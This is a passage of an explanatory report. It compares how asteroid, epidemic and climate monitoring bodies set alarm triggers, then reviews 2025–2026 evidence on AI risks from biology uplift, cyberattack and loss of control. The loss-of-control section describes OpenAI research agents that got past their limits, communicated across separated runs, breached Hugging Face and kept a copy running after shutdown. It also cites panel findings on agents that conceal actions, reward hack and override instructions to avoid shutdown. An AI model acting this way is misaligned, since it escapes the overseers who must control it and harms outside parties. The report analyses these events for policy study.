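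The scale helps astronomers describe a threat to the public, but it does not oblige anyone to act, so space agencies and observatories agreed on separate triggers for action. Two groups endorsed by the United Nations use these triggers: the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which connects observers and orbit analysts, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), which brings together the space agencies that might have to deflect an asteroid. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018) sets out three triggers.

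| Response | Chance of impact | Size | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Above 1% | Above 10 metres | No limit |
| Authorities plan for an impact on the ground | Above 10% | Above 20 metres | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG plans possible space missions | Above 1% | Above 50 metres | Within 50 years |

SMPAG describes the 1 percent figure as a compromise between alarming people needlessly and warning them too late. Planning on the ground has a higher threshold because analysts can't narrow down where the asteroid would fall until the probability is around 10 percent. Space missions need years of preparation, so their planning starts at a lower probability. The 20-metre limit reflects the 2013 event at Chelyabinsk, Russia, where an object about that size exploded in the air and injured more than 1,500 people.

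IAWN "shall" warn, but SMPAG and the authorities on the ground only "should" start planning, a difference in wording similar to the one between the two treaty clauses on precaution.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The triggers had their first real test in January 2025, with the asteroid 2024 YR4. Borzych (2025) reconstructed the episode for NASA from 36 interviews and about 900 emails in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*. Three centres, run by NASA, ESA and the Italian group NEODyS, calculated the asteroid's chance of hitting Earth on December 22, 2032.

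| Date | Event | Chance of hitting Earth |
|---|---|---|
| December 27, 2024 | A telescope in Chile finds the asteroid, two days after its closest approach | About 0.05% at first |
| January 27, 2025 | The three centres agree that it has passed 1%, which puts it at Torino level 3 | 1.2% |
| January 29 | IAWN issues its first formal warning outside an exercise | 1.3% |
| February 5 | SMPAG decides that it is too early to recommend space missions | About 1.9% |
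| February 18 | The probability peaks | 3.1% (NASA), 2.8% (ESA), 2.3% (NEODyS) |
| February 20 or 21 | It falls below 1% | Below 1% |
| February 24 | IAWN gives the all-clear | 0.004% |

The warning worked as planned. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) went out two days after the centres agreed, and the UN's space office passed it to member states the next day, even though wildfires had just closed the NASA laboratory that does the calculations and a new US administration was still learning the procedure. Because the threshold was already fixed, nobody had to persuade officials that a 1 percent chance deserved their attention. IAWN also decided in advance that it would write again if the probability passed 10 percent, fell below 1 percent, or was still above 1 percent when the asteroid faded from view (IAWN, 2025).

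SMPAG's trigger had less effect. The asteroid met all three conditions for planning a mission, since it was probably about 60 metres across, could hit Earth in less than eight years, and had a more than 1 percent chance of doing so. But SMPAG's members treated the thresholds as guidance and chose to wait until late April or early May, when the asteroid would be too faint for most telescopes.

That decision was reasonable, for the same reasons as in the earlier waiting example. New observations were arriving almost daily and would probably settle the question, and a three-month delay would use up little of the remaining time. But the lost months would have mattered if the probability had kept rising. When NASA engineers later worked through the possible missions, they found that a spacecraft to inspect the asteroid would ideally have left in December 2025, sooner than anyone could prepare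 one with current technology.

Some of the uncertainty was also avoidable. Radar can measure an asteroid's path very precisely, but only while the asteroid is close. The only suitable radar still working could have observed 2024 YR4 until about December 29, but NASA had not yet confirmed by then that the asteroid was at level 1. No automatic system alerted astronomers who study asteroids' size and composition, and some of them learned of the asteroid too late to use their instruments. Borzych recommends automatic alerts, and NASA tested one that April on another asteroid.

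### Why the probability rose before it collapsed

Better data made the danger look worse. Many people found this odd, but ESA (2025) explained at the time that it was expected. Astronomers can only narrow an asteroid's position eight years ahead to a long, thin region. The chance of impact is roughly the share of that region that Earth fills.

Suppose the region is a line 1.27 million kilometres long and the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere on it. Earth, about 12,700 kilometres wide, covers 1 percent of the line. New observations then rule out two-thirds of the line.

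- If Earth is in the third that remains, it now covers 3 percent of a shorter line, and the probability triples.
- If Earth is in the part that astronomers have ruled out, the probability drops to zero.

The second result is twice as likely as the first, so the average of the possible new estimates is still 1 percent. The real distribution is less even, but the same reasoning applies. A rise from 1 to 3 percent is a real increase in the danger as far as anyone knows, but people should not expect it to continue. At 3 percent, the next good observation was still more likely to rule out an impact than to point to one.

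A warning issued at a 1 percent chance of impact will be a false alarm about 99 times in 100. The designers accepted this because a warning does little harm. It can still lead to misinformation, though. One amateur posted a fairly accurate map of the possible impact zone online, a newspaper redrew it to include several countries that were not on the original, and smaller papers copied the error.

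### A danger the triggers did not cover

When the asteroid faded from view in 2025, it still had about a 4 percent chance of hitting the Moon. Debris could have damaged satellites or endangered people working on the Moon, but the alert triggers apply only to impacts on Earth. In February 2026, members of the network decided that impacts elsewhere do not require formal alerts, although they might notify more senior officials if people were at risk (IAWN, *Summary*, 2026).

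Most astronomers expected to wait until 2028 for another look at asteroid 2024 YR4. But ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) reports that a team found two short periods in February 2026 when the James Webb Space Telescope could pick it out against well-mapped stars. The resulting paper, *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026), predicts that the asteroid will miss the Moon's centre by 22,900 kilometres, give or take 800. The team also ruled out any collision with Earth in the next 100 years, according to AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026).

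The 10 percent trigger for planning on the ground has not been tested, because no asteroid larger than 30 metres has reached it. Organisers of an international exercise planned for 2027 have discussed using a scenario above that level so that emergency services have a reason to take part.

### Questions for judging an epidemic

No one can calculate the course of a new disease as they can an orbit. The World Health Organization (WHO) therefore relies on questions and expert judgment. Under the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement that covers nearly every country, a government that detects an unusual outbreak has to answer four questions:

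1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. A few diseases, including smallpox and new types of human influenza, require notification every time.

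WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern, after taking advice from an emergency committee of outside experts. The event must be extraordinary, put other countries at risk through the spread of disease, and be one that may need a coordinated international response. None of these criteria sets a numerical threshold, so experts can agree on every fact about an outbreak and still disagree about whether it qualifies.

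WHO's emergency committee met on January 22, 2020, to consider the new coronavirus in China, but its members could not agree on whether it was an emergency. They met again the next day, when China had 557 confirmed cases, and the committee advised against declaring one. WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020) records the members' "divergent views", along with their agreement that the situation was urgent and that they should meet again within days. Some members were uncomfortable with having to choose between a full emergency and nothing, and the committee suggested that WHO consider an intermediate level of alert.

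The committee met again on January 30. By then China had 7,711 confirmed cases and 170 deaths, and there were 83 cases in 18 other countries, according to WHO (2020). The virus had spread from person to person in three countries outside China. This time the committee agreed that the outbreak satisfied the criteria for an emergency, and the Director-General declared one that day.

Confirmed cases in China had risen about fourteenfold in a week. Part of the increase came from more testing, but it still shows why a week's delay does more harm in an epidemic than it did with 2024 YR4, whose possible impact date was fixed. A numerical trigger may not have helped, though. A rule based on confirmed cases would have depended on how many people China was testing, and a rule based on transmission in several countries would probably not have been met on January 23.

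The slow response to the declaration probably did more harm than the week of hesitation. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026), a commentary on regulators' failures to recognise new dangers, distinguishes failing to detect a threat from failing to act on it, and quotes a later verdict that "February 2020 was a lost month". Many governments took strong measures only in March, around the time WHO began to call the outbreak a pandemic. That word had no legal meaning in the regulations at the time.

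WHO's Director-General can also overrule the emergency committee. In July 2022, he declared an emergency over mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, although nine members advised against it and six were in favour. This discretion lets WHO act when experts are divided, but it also makes emergency declarations harder to predict and exposes one official to pressure.

### A higher level of alert

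Governments amended the regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025 for countries that had not rejected them. The United States had done so that July. The amendments add a "pandemic emergency", which the Director-General can declare when an international emergency involves a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

- It is spreading widely in several countries, or there is a high risk that it will.
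- It is overwhelming their health systems, or there is a high risk that it will.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or there is a high risk that it will.
- It needs rapid, fair and closely coordinated international action that involves all parts of government and society.

The phrase "high risk" lets WHO declare a pandemic emergency before the worst has happened. But in January 2020 the committee wanted a lower level of alert for when the evidence was still unclear, and governments later added a higher one instead. The new level may help prevent a repeat of the inaction of February 2020, but it does little for experts who are unsure whether to raise the first alarm.

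WHO still regularly uses emergency committees. In November 2026, it updated its recommendations on an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo after one of these committees met (WHO (2026)).

### Climate science without an alarm

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses research on climate change but does not issue alarms. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set it up in 1988, and its reports are meant to inform policy without recommending any particular policy. Every five to eight years, hundreds of scientists review the published literature and judge how reliable its findings are.

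They express those judgments on two separate scales. Likelihood is the probability of a result, where "likely" means at least 66 percent, "very likely" at least 90 percent and "virtually certain" at least 99 percent. Confidence runs from very low to very high and reflects the quality and amount of evidence for a finding and how far experts agree on it.

The difference resembles the one between the two urns in the betting experiment. A person might put the chance of drawing red at 50 percent for either urn, but with very high confidence for the urn with known contents and very low confidence for the other, a difference that the probability alone would not show.

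In its 2021 report, the IPCC found with high confidence that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would likely warm the planet by 2.5 to 4°C in the long run. By the IPCC's definition of "likely", there may be up to one chance in three that the true figure lies outside this range. Readers can easily mistake the range for the limits of what might happen, and for a catastrophic risk the figures outside it may matter most.

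### Line-by-line approval

Scientists write the full reports, which run to thousands of pages, but few politicians read more than the summary. Government delegates approve each line of that summary by consensus. The scientists who drafted it attend the meetings and can refuse changes that contradict the underlying report.

Governments that have approved each sentence of an IPCC summary find it hard to dispute the science later. This is part of the reason EPA and the International Court of Justice could rely on IPCC findings in the decisions described earlier. But any delegation can also hold up a sentence it finds inconvenient. In 2014, delegates removed figures grouping countries' emissions by income from one summary, because some governments feared the figures would be used against them in treaty talks. The material stayed in the full report, which suggests that approval affects what politicians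 notice more than what scientists conclude.

### Does consensus hide the extremes?

In 2013 the historian Keynyn Brysse and three colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint and fear the embarrassment of a false alarm, so they hesitate to publish alarming estimates. Seeking consensus can strengthen this tendency, because a group agrees more readily on a moderate range than on an outcome that only some members find plausible.

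Sea level is the critics' best example. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because the IPCC thought the research was too weak to support a figure. The IPCC said so in the report, but the range was repeated more widely than the caveat. Headline estimates from the ozone models of the early 1980s had also left out a process that scientists could not yet calculate.

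The IPCC handled this better in 2021. For very high emissions, it projected a likely sea level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100, but added that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out because of "deep uncertainty" about ice sheets. It had low confidence in the larger figure but still published it, which gave cities planning flood barriers both of the figures they need.

The criticism does not apply equally to every subject. Projections of average temperature have held up well over several decades, and some errors have overstated the danger. The 2007 report also claimed that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, a figure with no sound basis, which the IPCC withdrew in 2010. Consensus is a good filter for such claims, but it works less well for a catastrophic risk, where a minority's reasonable worry may deserve a response long before most experts share it.

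### Four features of a monitoring body

The three designs can be compared on four features, which can also be used to judge the bodies that now watch advanced AI.

| Feature | Asteroid network | WHO | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data | Observers share measurements openly, but many mid-sized asteroids remain unfound | Depends heavily on governments' reports, though WHO can ask them to verify unofficial ones | Published research, which can be years behind events |
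| Independence from those regulated | High, since nobody owns or profits from an asteroid | Outside experts advise, but affected governments supply much of the data | Scientists write the reports, but governments approve the summaries |
| Triggers fixed in advance | Yes, for probability, size and time | Set questions, without numbers | None |
| Duty on someone to respond | IAWN must warn, but planning is only recommended | Governments must report outbreaks, but WHO's emergency recommendations are not binding | None |

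Asteroid monitors have the easiest task with respect to the first two features. Anyone with a good telescope can check their data, and three centres calculate the risk independently. WHO often has to ask for information from a government that stands to lose trade and tourism by providing it. A numerical trigger would not solve this problem and might make it worse, because a government that knew the threshold would have a reason to keep its reported cases just below it.

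Fixed numerical thresholds also need a quantity that closely tracks the danger. An asteroid's position does, and analysts have tested their equations on thousands of other objects. Case counts early in an epidemic are less reliable because they depend on the number of tests as well as the number of infections. Expert judgment can account for this, and for hazards nobody foresaw when writing the rules, but it is slower and allows experts to hesitate when an alarm would be unwelcome.

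The duty to respond is weak in all three designs. SMPAG was free to postpone planning after its trigger had been met, and governments were free to do little for a month after WHO's declaration. In 2018, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait blocked a text that would have "welcomed" an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming, even though countries had requested the report three years earlier. The ozone treaty's compulsory reviews go further, but they don't oblige governments to tighten the limits.

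Governments are reluctant to promise a costly response to evidence they haven't seen, but they could commit to smaller steps, such as publishing a decision and the reasons for it within a fixed number of days. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) came close to doing this in February 2025, when it explained why it was waiting and said when it would reconsider.

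## What does the evidence show about catastrophic risks from AI?

The asteroid network can raise an alarm at a 1 percent chance of impact because astronomers can calculate that chance, but nobody can calculate the chance of a catastrophe from advanced AI. Researchers study the main hazards separately: biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Some of the evidence comes from real events and some from experiments. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so for all three hazards researchers have to infer from this evidence whether more capable systems might cause one.

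### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The main biological worry is uplift, the extra ability to do harm that an AI system gives a person beyond what existing tools provide. By early 2025, AI models did very well on written tests. For example, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. But a written test cannot show whether an untrained person could do the laboratory work with a model's help.

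Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, directly tested whether LLMs help novices do hands-on biology. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

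Both groups worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that biologists use as a research tool. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

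Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, and so did five without it (6.6 percent). Chance could easily explain that difference. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. More of the AI group also reached each of 21 of the 22 tracked intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

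The models may still have helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. But so few people succeeded that a trial of this size had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing the core tasks, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, therefore expressed only "some confidence there was not a large effect" in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

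The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Unlike an attacker, participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. But an attacker could spend more than eight weeks and would have better models. Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, all now more than a year old, and GPT-5 became available only two weeks before the end. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

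### Why did the novices fail?

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people acquire by doing and watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. If tacit knowledge is the main reason, better models would help novices only a little.

Another possibility is that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the notebooks and AI conversations from the DNA assembly task. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them, or 21 percent, finished, which made hands-on skill look like the obstacle. But many had requested wrong pieces of DNA along with the right ones. In their last attempts, 27 participants used a wrong combination and another four used the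 wrong method. Only 29 people had attempted something that could have worked, and 12 of those, or 41 percent, succeeded.

Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift, which is plausible. But the 41 percent figure may be too high for an average novice, because people who chose the right pieces despite poor advice were probably more capable than the rest. Correct advice in a conversation also has to work in the laboratory, and only another trial can test whether it does.

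In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so a lack of experience is a weak safeguard. They draw on about sixty years of combined laboratory experience, but they did not measure what novices can do. Their paper is also not fully independent of the reanalysis, since both come from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and share an author.

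### Newer biology tests

Novices gained much more from AI on computer-based tasks than on hands-on work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices computer-based biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four tests with available expert scores, the novices with AI also outscored the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI.

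The models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them, so the participants were probably not using them to their full ability. Almost 90 percent of participants said they had little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The study was small, with 57 participants, only ten of whom did the written tests, and everyone knew whether they were using AI.

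One study probably found a fourfold gain and the other no clear gain because they tested different kinds of work, not because of the models' age, since both mainly used models from the same period. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a research review, reaches a similar conclusion. It adds that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, trials with novices may leave out the people whom AI helps most.

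Written tests are also becoming less useful. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many benchmark tasks no longer distinguish well between models. Recent improvements are concentrated in difficult tasks, which researchers think are more relevant to real danger.

Some developers now run their own uplift trials. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, some using the company's new model, Beam, and others using a competing model, Kimi K3. The trial was small, covered one virus and involved no laboratory work, and its result was not statistically significant. Because the trial compared Beam with a rival model, it could test whether releasing Beam would add to the danger, but not how much danger AI models already pose compared with the internet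 alone. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

### What developers concluded about their own models

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before anyone can run an eight-week trial on it. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic assessed its Claude Mythos 5.1 model against its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, concludes that the model had crossed the lower threshold because it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not crossed the higher threshold, which would have required it to do the work of the rare experts needed to develop new weapons.

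The first conclusion seems to conflict with the laboratory trial, but it concerns a model about a year newer, and "meaningfully help" is a looser standard than a measured increase in completed tasks. A company that is unsure may also assume the danger is real and add safeguards, as Anthropic has done with the version it sells to the public.

In November, Anthropic decided that the next version, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold either. Its evidence included an exercise (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*) in which specialists had 16 hours to work with the model on demanding scientific problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the specialists' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with an earlier model. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for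 feasibility, and the model often overestimated the originality of small variations on existing work.

Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, agrees with the decision but asks what result would have crossed the threshold. He also doubts that this kind of test would reveal a sudden improvement in advance. This is a serious weakness, because the exercise shows that the model saves experts a lot of time and still has poor judgment, but not how close the model is to overcoming that limitation.

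All the evidence on biological weapons comes from tests and exercises, not from an attack. It supports the claim that AI gives people useful knowledge, but there is weaker evidence that this knowledge now helps novices in a laboratory. The trials did not test the further steps that a mass-casualty attack would require, including producing enough of an agent and spreading it.

### Cyberattack

A cyberattack can happen entirely on a computer, so the gap between a test and the real activity is smaller. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that, without safeguards, people could misuse its new model's cybersecurity skills to cause serious damage. Fable is the public version of the model. Mythos is the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, which Anthropic gave to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The company reported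 that its models had already helped defenders secure critically important software.

That work shows both a benefit and a danger. Defenders have to find a weakness before they can repair it, but an attacker could use the same discovery to break in. The result depends partly on who finds the weakness first and how quickly the software's owners and users install the repair.

Capabilities kept improving during the year. In September, Anthropic reported that version 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber skills of any model it had released and substantially outperformed its Claude Opus 5 model on almost all the company's tests. Anthropic also began letting every user of the public version search source code for vulnerabilities, while still blocking riskier requests. It said it had found no critical way around its safeguards. Anthropic kept the two versions separate for 5.2, and *Introducing Claude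 Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how organisations can apply for the less restricted one.

Developers have commercial reasons to call their products powerful, so these claims deserve some caution. But the intrusion at Hugging Face, described below, is evidence that did not come from a sales announcement.

Criminals and governments also carry out attacks that involve AI, though it can be hard to tell how much the AI mattered. In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Futurism's account of Binance's investigation describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the tool was Binance's own and that nothing else in the attack needed AI. On his account, the attack is better evidence that companies' AI tools create new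 weaknesses than that AI makes attackers more skilful.

A theft of this size is serious but far from a catastrophe. To cause a catastrophe, attackers would probably have to disable something people need to survive, such as electricity or water, across a large area for a long time. Finding software flaws is one step towards that, but attackers would also need access to the right systems, and operators would have to fail to restore service. The benchmark results do not measure those later steps, so they support concern about severe damage more strongly than they support any particular forecast of catastrophe.

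### OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face

The most important evidence on loss of control comes from an accident. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was training and evaluating AI agents, systems that carry out long series of actions without a person approving each one, on cybersecurity tasks. Some of the agents got past the limits OpenAI had set and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, whose platform more than 18 million developers use. No human directed the individual steps.

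Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, used OpenAI's disclosures to reconstruct the sequence.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | An OpenAI team sees forbidden internet access but does not shut anything down |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
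| July 5 to 7 | Another alert reveals a serious breach of an internal system. OpenAI makes partial repairs, then resumes the work |
| July 10 to 13 | About 700 agents take part in the intrusion at Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach publicly |
| July 20 | OpenAI confirms that its models were involved |
| July 23 to 25 | OpenAI shuts down the research models, then stops training and running them |
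| July 29 | OpenAI finds one last copy still running |

Before the intrusion, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep their runs separate. Agents extracted files from Hugging Face and exposed credentials for its systems. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general later opened inquiries. Nguyen and colleagues report that other companies and researchers have since disclosed at least a dozen more cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI.

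The public record still has gaps. Most of it comes from OpenAI, Hugging Face, and an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. METR acknowledged that the investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach extended, or whether the planned repairs were adequate.

### Misaligned agents or careless management?

In September 2026, 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly published a brief on the incident, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. They regard it as one of the clearest real-world warnings so far of one possible route to loss of control. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, explains in the announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that researchers had long worried about three conditions:

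- a misaligned goal, meaning one that conflicts with what people intended
- the capability to pursue it
- an environment that allows it

He says all three came together that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory".

The panel's immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It is more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that pursue their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. One known cause is reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. The panel also expects agents to become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

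The panel had raised this concern before the incident. According to Rudaw, its preliminary report found "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" and described laboratory cases in which systems overrode safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. The new brief does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. The panel says this uncertainty is not evidence that AI systems will remain controllable, and that stopping the agents in July does not prove that people could stop more capable ones.

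Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject the panel's emphasis on misalignment. They say the system did exactly what its makers had built it to do, and that harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and barely enforces its rules. They think the panel presented a familiar failure of security and corporate conduct as a technical mystery.

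Tucker and colleagues also object to treating the agents' messages as evidence of motives. They argue that a language model produces text that is plausible given its training data and the situation, so a message that sounds like a confession or a plan need not reveal an intention. The panel said it used words such as "goal" and "cheat" only as shorthand for observable behaviour. They reply that the panel did not keep to this, for example when it suggested that agents had willingly given up a reward for the good of the group.

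Nguyen and colleagues make a similar argument about management. They note that OpenAI had deliberately loosened its rules for some of the work, and that its staff let the evaluations continue after several warnings. The researchers see no evidence that the agents "could not be controlled", and they warn that investigators who begin with the models' behaviour may end up defending the company.

The timeline strongly supports the critics on oversight. OpenAI had its first warning more than six weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face and could have stopped the work then. The disclosed events do not show that agents resisted a shutdown. The copy still running on July 29 suggests instead that OpenAI had lost track of its own systems.

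But the critics' account is compatible with misalignment. OpenAI did not want its agents to break into another company, so their behaviour conflicted with its intentions even if its training and rules explain why they did it. And the "permissive environment" in the panel's account largely consists of the failures that the critics describe. The two sides disagree more about how to prevent a recurrence than about what happened.

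Good security and a credible threat of legal liability should be enough for future systems too if the critics are right, but if the panel is right, those measures may work only until agents can understand them and plan around them. The incident doesn't show which view is correct, because OpenAI did not run the agents under good safeguards. It would be more useful to give similar agents tasks in a well-secured environment and record how often they try to break the rules, and how often they succeed, as models improve.

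The panel notes that some catastrophic losses could be too large for a single company to cover. Tucker and colleagues answer that corporate misbehaviour already justifies action, without relying on disputed forecasts of disaster. That is a good reason to enforce existing law now, but liability is a weaker deterrent when the damage would exceed everything a company owns.

In September, another developer, Anthropic, raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its own models from "very low" to "low". It said it had become more uncertain after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The change is small and the categories are vague, but it was a response to observed behaviour.

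### AI that speeds up AI research

All this evidence goes out of date quickly if AI systems help to build their successors. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that delivers models to users.

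These numbers cover only tasks that people chose to hand over, so they do not mean that agents did 46 percent of OpenAI's research. Researchers presumably hand over more of the work they expect agents to manage, so part of the rise could reflect staff getting better at choosing tasks. Even so, a doubling in seven months is fast compared with the time it takes to design, run and publish a laboratory trial.

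According to Mowshowitz, METR concluded in November 2026 that AI was speeding up overall AI research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If that factor applied to all the work, a year's research would take a little over six months, or four months at the higher figure. Progress in the models might speed up less, because research also depends on computing power and on waiting for experiments to finish.

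People disagree about how alarming this is. In September, Anthropic assessed the risk from automated AI research as low because its model remained well below the level of its human researchers and was speeding up the company's work in line with existing trends. Mowshowitz thinks that by November the company should have treated one of its thresholds for AI autonomy as crossed. A steady trend can still leave regulators too little time, so Anthropic's observation that nothing had departed from the trend is only partly reassuring.

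The earlier calculation about waiting for research depended mainly on *q*, the chance that irreversible harm occurs before the research is finished. Faster AI development probably raises *q*. The biology trial is a small example of research lagging behind development. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, and developers had released newer models by then.

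### What experts predicted, and what happened

When direct evidence is thin, people often turn to expert opinion. The biology trial offered an unusual chance to check such opinions, because researchers collected forecasts before anyone knew the result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects) what share of novices would complete the three core tasks.

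| Group | Median forecast without AI | Median forecast with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about laboratory work but made the worst predictions, possibly because experts forget how difficult their skills were to learn. Each group was small, however, so this single comparison is not enough evidence that specialists are generally worse forecasters.

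Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. They defined "major" as at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent, but respondents disagreed widely, with the middle half of the answers running from 0.005 to 1 percent, a two-hundredfold range.

After learning the trial's results, 26 people lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. Among those who answered both surveys, the median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The range of answers also narrowed considerably. Some of this narrowing came from the new evidence, but respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, and moving towards the group does not in itself make people more accurate.

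When asked to imagine that AI raised the novices' success rate from 5 to 25 percent, the forecasters put the chance of a major outbreak at 0.7 percent, more than double the original figure. But they predicted that a repeat of the trial would find only 7 percent of the AI group succeeding in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. They had overestimated AI earlier and may have overcorrected in these predictions.

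### Surveys and warnings from AI researchers

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. If the respondents are typical of the field, concern about its pace is no longer confined to a small group of campaigners.

Whether survey respondents are typical depends on who received the survey and how many answered. Suppose that researchers invite 1,000 people, 200 reply, and 110 (55 percent) want to slow or stop AI development. The share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 11 percent, if none of the others agree, to 91 percent, if all of them do. The true share is probably far from both extremes, but people who worry about a subject may be more willing to answer questions about it. Careful survey designers compare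 those who replied with those who did not, for example by seniority, country and field.

The combined figure for "slowing or stopping" includes researchers who would like a few more months of testing and researchers who want a ban. Some might support an international agreement but oppose a slowdown by one country alone, so a legislator could not tell from the figure which measure the researchers would support.

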